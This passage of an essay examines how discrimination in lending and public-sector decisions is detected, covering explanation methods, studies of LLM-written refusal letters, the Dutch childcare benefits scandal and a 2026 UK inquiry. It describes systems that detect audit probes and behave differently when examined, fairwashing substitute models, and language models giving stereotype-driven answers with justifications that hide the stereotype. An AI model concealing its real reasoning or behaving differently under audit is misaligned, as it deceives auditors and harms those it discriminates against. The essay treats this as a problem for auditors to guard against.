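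Counting outcomes reveals discrimination only between groups that someone thinks to compare. Suppose a lender receives 50 applications from each of four groups. It approves 20 of the men born in the country, 40 of the women born there, 40 of the migrant men and 20 of the migrant women. The approval rate is 60% for men, for women, for migrants and for people born in the country. Yet migrant women get a loan half as often as other women. An auditor who checked sex and migration separately would miss this.

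A model can also approve two groups at equal rates while weighing their applications differently. Popoola and Sheppard describe two loan applicants who differ only in their group and who both get a loan. The model takes more off her score for debts and adds more to his for income. A count of approvals would not show this difference, but because of it she could be refused a loan later if her debts grew.

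Leslie is therefore right that a team needs some insight into its model to find the source of a bias and judge whether an inference is acceptable. His claim is weaker for discovering discrimination in the first place, which outsiders can often do from the decisions alone. He also recommends group measures, so the practical disagreement is small. But a regulator should not accept "nobody can interpret this model" as a reason for having no such figures.

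### Explanations that conceal bias

A dishonest lender could use explanations to hide discrimination. The explanation methods LIME and SHAP test a model on altered applications, many of which describe implausible applicants.

Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that this makes deception possible. A lender can build a system that recognises the artificial applications and scores them by a harmless rule, while applying a discriminatory rule to real people. The explanation then mostly describes the harmless rule. Other researchers have studied *fairwashing*, in which an organisation gives an auditor a fair-looking substitute model that appears to explain the real one.

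Popoola and Sheppard surveyed more than 300 publications on fairness and explanation, and conclude that post-hoc methods can never certify that an explanation system is fair. They call a system fair if people who are alike in every relevant respect get the same explanation, whatever their group. They argue that nobody can establish this from observed inputs and outputs without assumptions about what causes what.

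The survey's warning about certificates is sound, but explanations still have some value as evidence. As with a language model's written reasoning, a sign of bias deserves investigation, though the lack of one proves little. An auditor should therefore also ask to run the lender's actual model on real applications and compare its outputs with the decisions customers received, because a lender would find it much harder to prepare special answers for those.

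An explanation can conceal discrimination even when the lender is honest. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses earlier work by Turpin and colleagues, who gave language models questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. The models often gave answers influenced by a stereotype, then wrote plausible justifications that did not mention it.

### Explanations that are worse for some groups

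Honest explanations can also be less accurate for some people than for others. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) tested six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on five language models. Much of the text consisted of sentence pairs that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". The researchers measured whether the explanations reflected what the models had based their outputs on, how much the explanations changed when the input changed slightly, and how complicated they were.

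The researchers found a statistically significant difference between male and female texts in 72.4% of 5,040 combinations of data, model, explanation method, measure and repeated run, and a difference they considered large enough to matter in 54.8%. The differences persisted when they trained two models from scratch on balanced data, which suggests that the explanation methods themselves contribute.

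These numbers are less alarming than they sound. The threshold for counting a difference as meaningful was low. At that threshold, a text from the favoured sex would get the better explanation about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference. The favoured sex was sometimes men and sometimes women. In half of the datasets, the task was to identify the gender in a sentence, which is unlike deciding on a loan. The models were also small and old. The study is good evidence that explanation quality can vary by gender, but not that women who apply for credit get worse explanations.

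Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, studied cases closer to real refusals. They trained models on data about credit, employment, school and law school, and picked 100 people from each dataset whom the models had marked as a risk. Five language models then turned the SHAP values behind each result into a short letter, which the researchers could check against those values.

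The employment data came from a survey in Saudi Arabia, and the imagined decision was to refuse a promotion to someone likely to leave. Having one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 letters, apparently because people usually think more experience is better. Of the women, 53% had this little experience, compared with 26% of the men. As a result, the letters correctly showed whether the most important factor helped or hurt the employee for only 37% of the women, compared with 70% of the men. A woman who believed her letter might spend years gaining experience that would not help her.

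The employees' circumstances caused the gap, not the word "woman" in the prompt. The researchers found a similar gap by age, and relabelling young employees as older barely changed the accuracy of their letters. Hiding such labels therefore doesn't solve the problem, and it made GPT-4o mini misstate more facts about women. Better models did solve it in this study, since neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor GPT-4.1, the two most accurate models, produced any significant gap in accuracy between groups.

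When the prompt included an applicant's race, Claude Sonnet 4.6 assured 38% of non-white law school applicants, but only 12% of white ones, that characteristics such as race had played no part in the decision. Letters were limited to 250 words, so these assurances left less room to explain the decision. Letters to non-white applicants, the people most likely to worry about discrimination, covered 14.7% of the less important factors when the prompt included race and 28% when it did not.

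Van den Bulck and colleagues invented the decisions, and one of their datasets dates from the 1970s, so the exact figures will not apply to a modern lender. But any organisation that generates letters from SHAP values can use their method, comparing the letters with the values and counting the errors for each group.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or serious errors in their claims for childcare benefits. From 2013 it used software that scored applications by their risk of being incorrect. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but the software did not show them why a score was high.

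After a review, officials sometimes demanded a whole year's benefit back because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and some families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. Software caused only part of the harm. The authority also investigated whole childcare agencies on suspicion of fraud, and for years officials and courts applied the repayment rules very harshly.

Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no useful answer. When some finally obtained their files in 2019, the authority had blacked out many pages. Officials could not explain the scores, parents could not contest accusations they did not understand, and nobody had made the authority publicly defend its use of nationality.

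In this case, an honest explanation to one person could have exposed the discrimination, because nationality was a direct input rather than a hidden proxy. A single letter saying "your score was higher because you are not a Dutch citizen" would have been damning. The lender could not send a letter like that to the loan applicants in group B, because it has nothing comparable to admit.

People who could compare cases or demand documents uncovered the truth. A lawyer represented many of the families, journalists obtained internal records, and members of parliament kept questioning ministers. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority, which could inspect the system, concluded that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. A parliamentary inquiry that December called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

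### The British inquiry of 2026

In September 2026 the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that existing law leaves people exposed to similar harms. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), draws on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. It concludes that harm is more likely when systems are opaque, and also because people often do not know that an organisation has used AI in a way that affects them. It considers the risks particularly acute for groups such as Black and minority ethnic people, and gives the example of prisoner profiling that disproportionately affects them.

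The committee also heard from Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, about the British tax authority's attempt to find child benefit claimants who had left the country. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), she said that in 63% of those cases people had not left permanently. Some might have returned through the Republic of Ireland and crossed the land border into Northern Ireland, and others had never taken their flight.

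A family can easily correct such a mistake if the authority writes, "We have no record of your return." But no family could tell from its own letter that the method was likely to fail for people who often travel through Ireland, because finding that pattern requires counting the errors by region.

Outsiders may struggle even to discover which tools the government uses. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, relied partly on freedom of information requests to study AI in the immigration system. One tool it covers helps officials identify and prioritise cases.

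The committee wants a new law requiring organisations to disclose their use of AI when it could significantly affect people. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the committee's call for a "full and comprehensible explanation of what it is being used for". This would help a prisoner learn that software had profiled him, but he would still not know whether it gave Black prisoners higher scores than white prisoners with similar records.

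Other proposals would do more to prevent discrimination. Companies that design, develop or use high-risk systems would have to check for unacceptable risks to human rights, and some systems would need approval before use. The committee also warns that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" does not amount to meaningful human involvement (UK Parliament, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). The Dutch officials, for example, reviewed scores that came without an explanation.

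A right to inspect systems will not protect many people if the inspectors cannot afford to use it. Stephenson told the committee that her commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, while its responsibilities had grown. She and the Information Commissioner's Office also confirmed that neither body has the power to approve or block an AI product in advance.

### The data that bias tests require

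Anyone who compares groups has to know who belongs to each one. Leslie notes that information about protected characteristics is often unavailable or unreliable. Many lenders do not ask about ethnicity, and applicants may fear what a lender would do with the answer. The Dutch case shows that this fear is reasonable, because the tax authority used its data on nationality to decide whom to investigate.

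Privacy law generally requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office acknowledged the tension, telling the committee that one might argue a model with more information will be fairer and less biased. That argument could justify collecting almost anything. The case for collecting data to *test* a model is narrower, because the model never needs to receive that data.

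A lender can test for discrimination without asking everyone for sensitive data, but each method has a drawback. Pairs of invented applications do not show how a neutral rule affects a population. Voluntary surveys may miss the people who most distrust the lender. The lender could guess people's groups from their names or postcodes, but wrong guesses make the gap in approval rates look smaller. If one guess in five were wrong in the loan example, the approval rates would appear to be 62% and 38% instead of 70% and 30%, and the ratio between them would rise from 0.43 to 0.61.

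Separating the people who test for discrimination from the people who make the decisions is safer. An independent body could hold the sensitive data, match it with the lender's decisions and return only the rates for each group, leaving out groups so small that the figures would identify someone. Van den Bulck and colleagues' results support the same separation for letters. Withholding race and sex from the language models removed most of the differences in the letters' topics and tone. But the researchers could find the remaining errors only because they knew which letters had gone to women.
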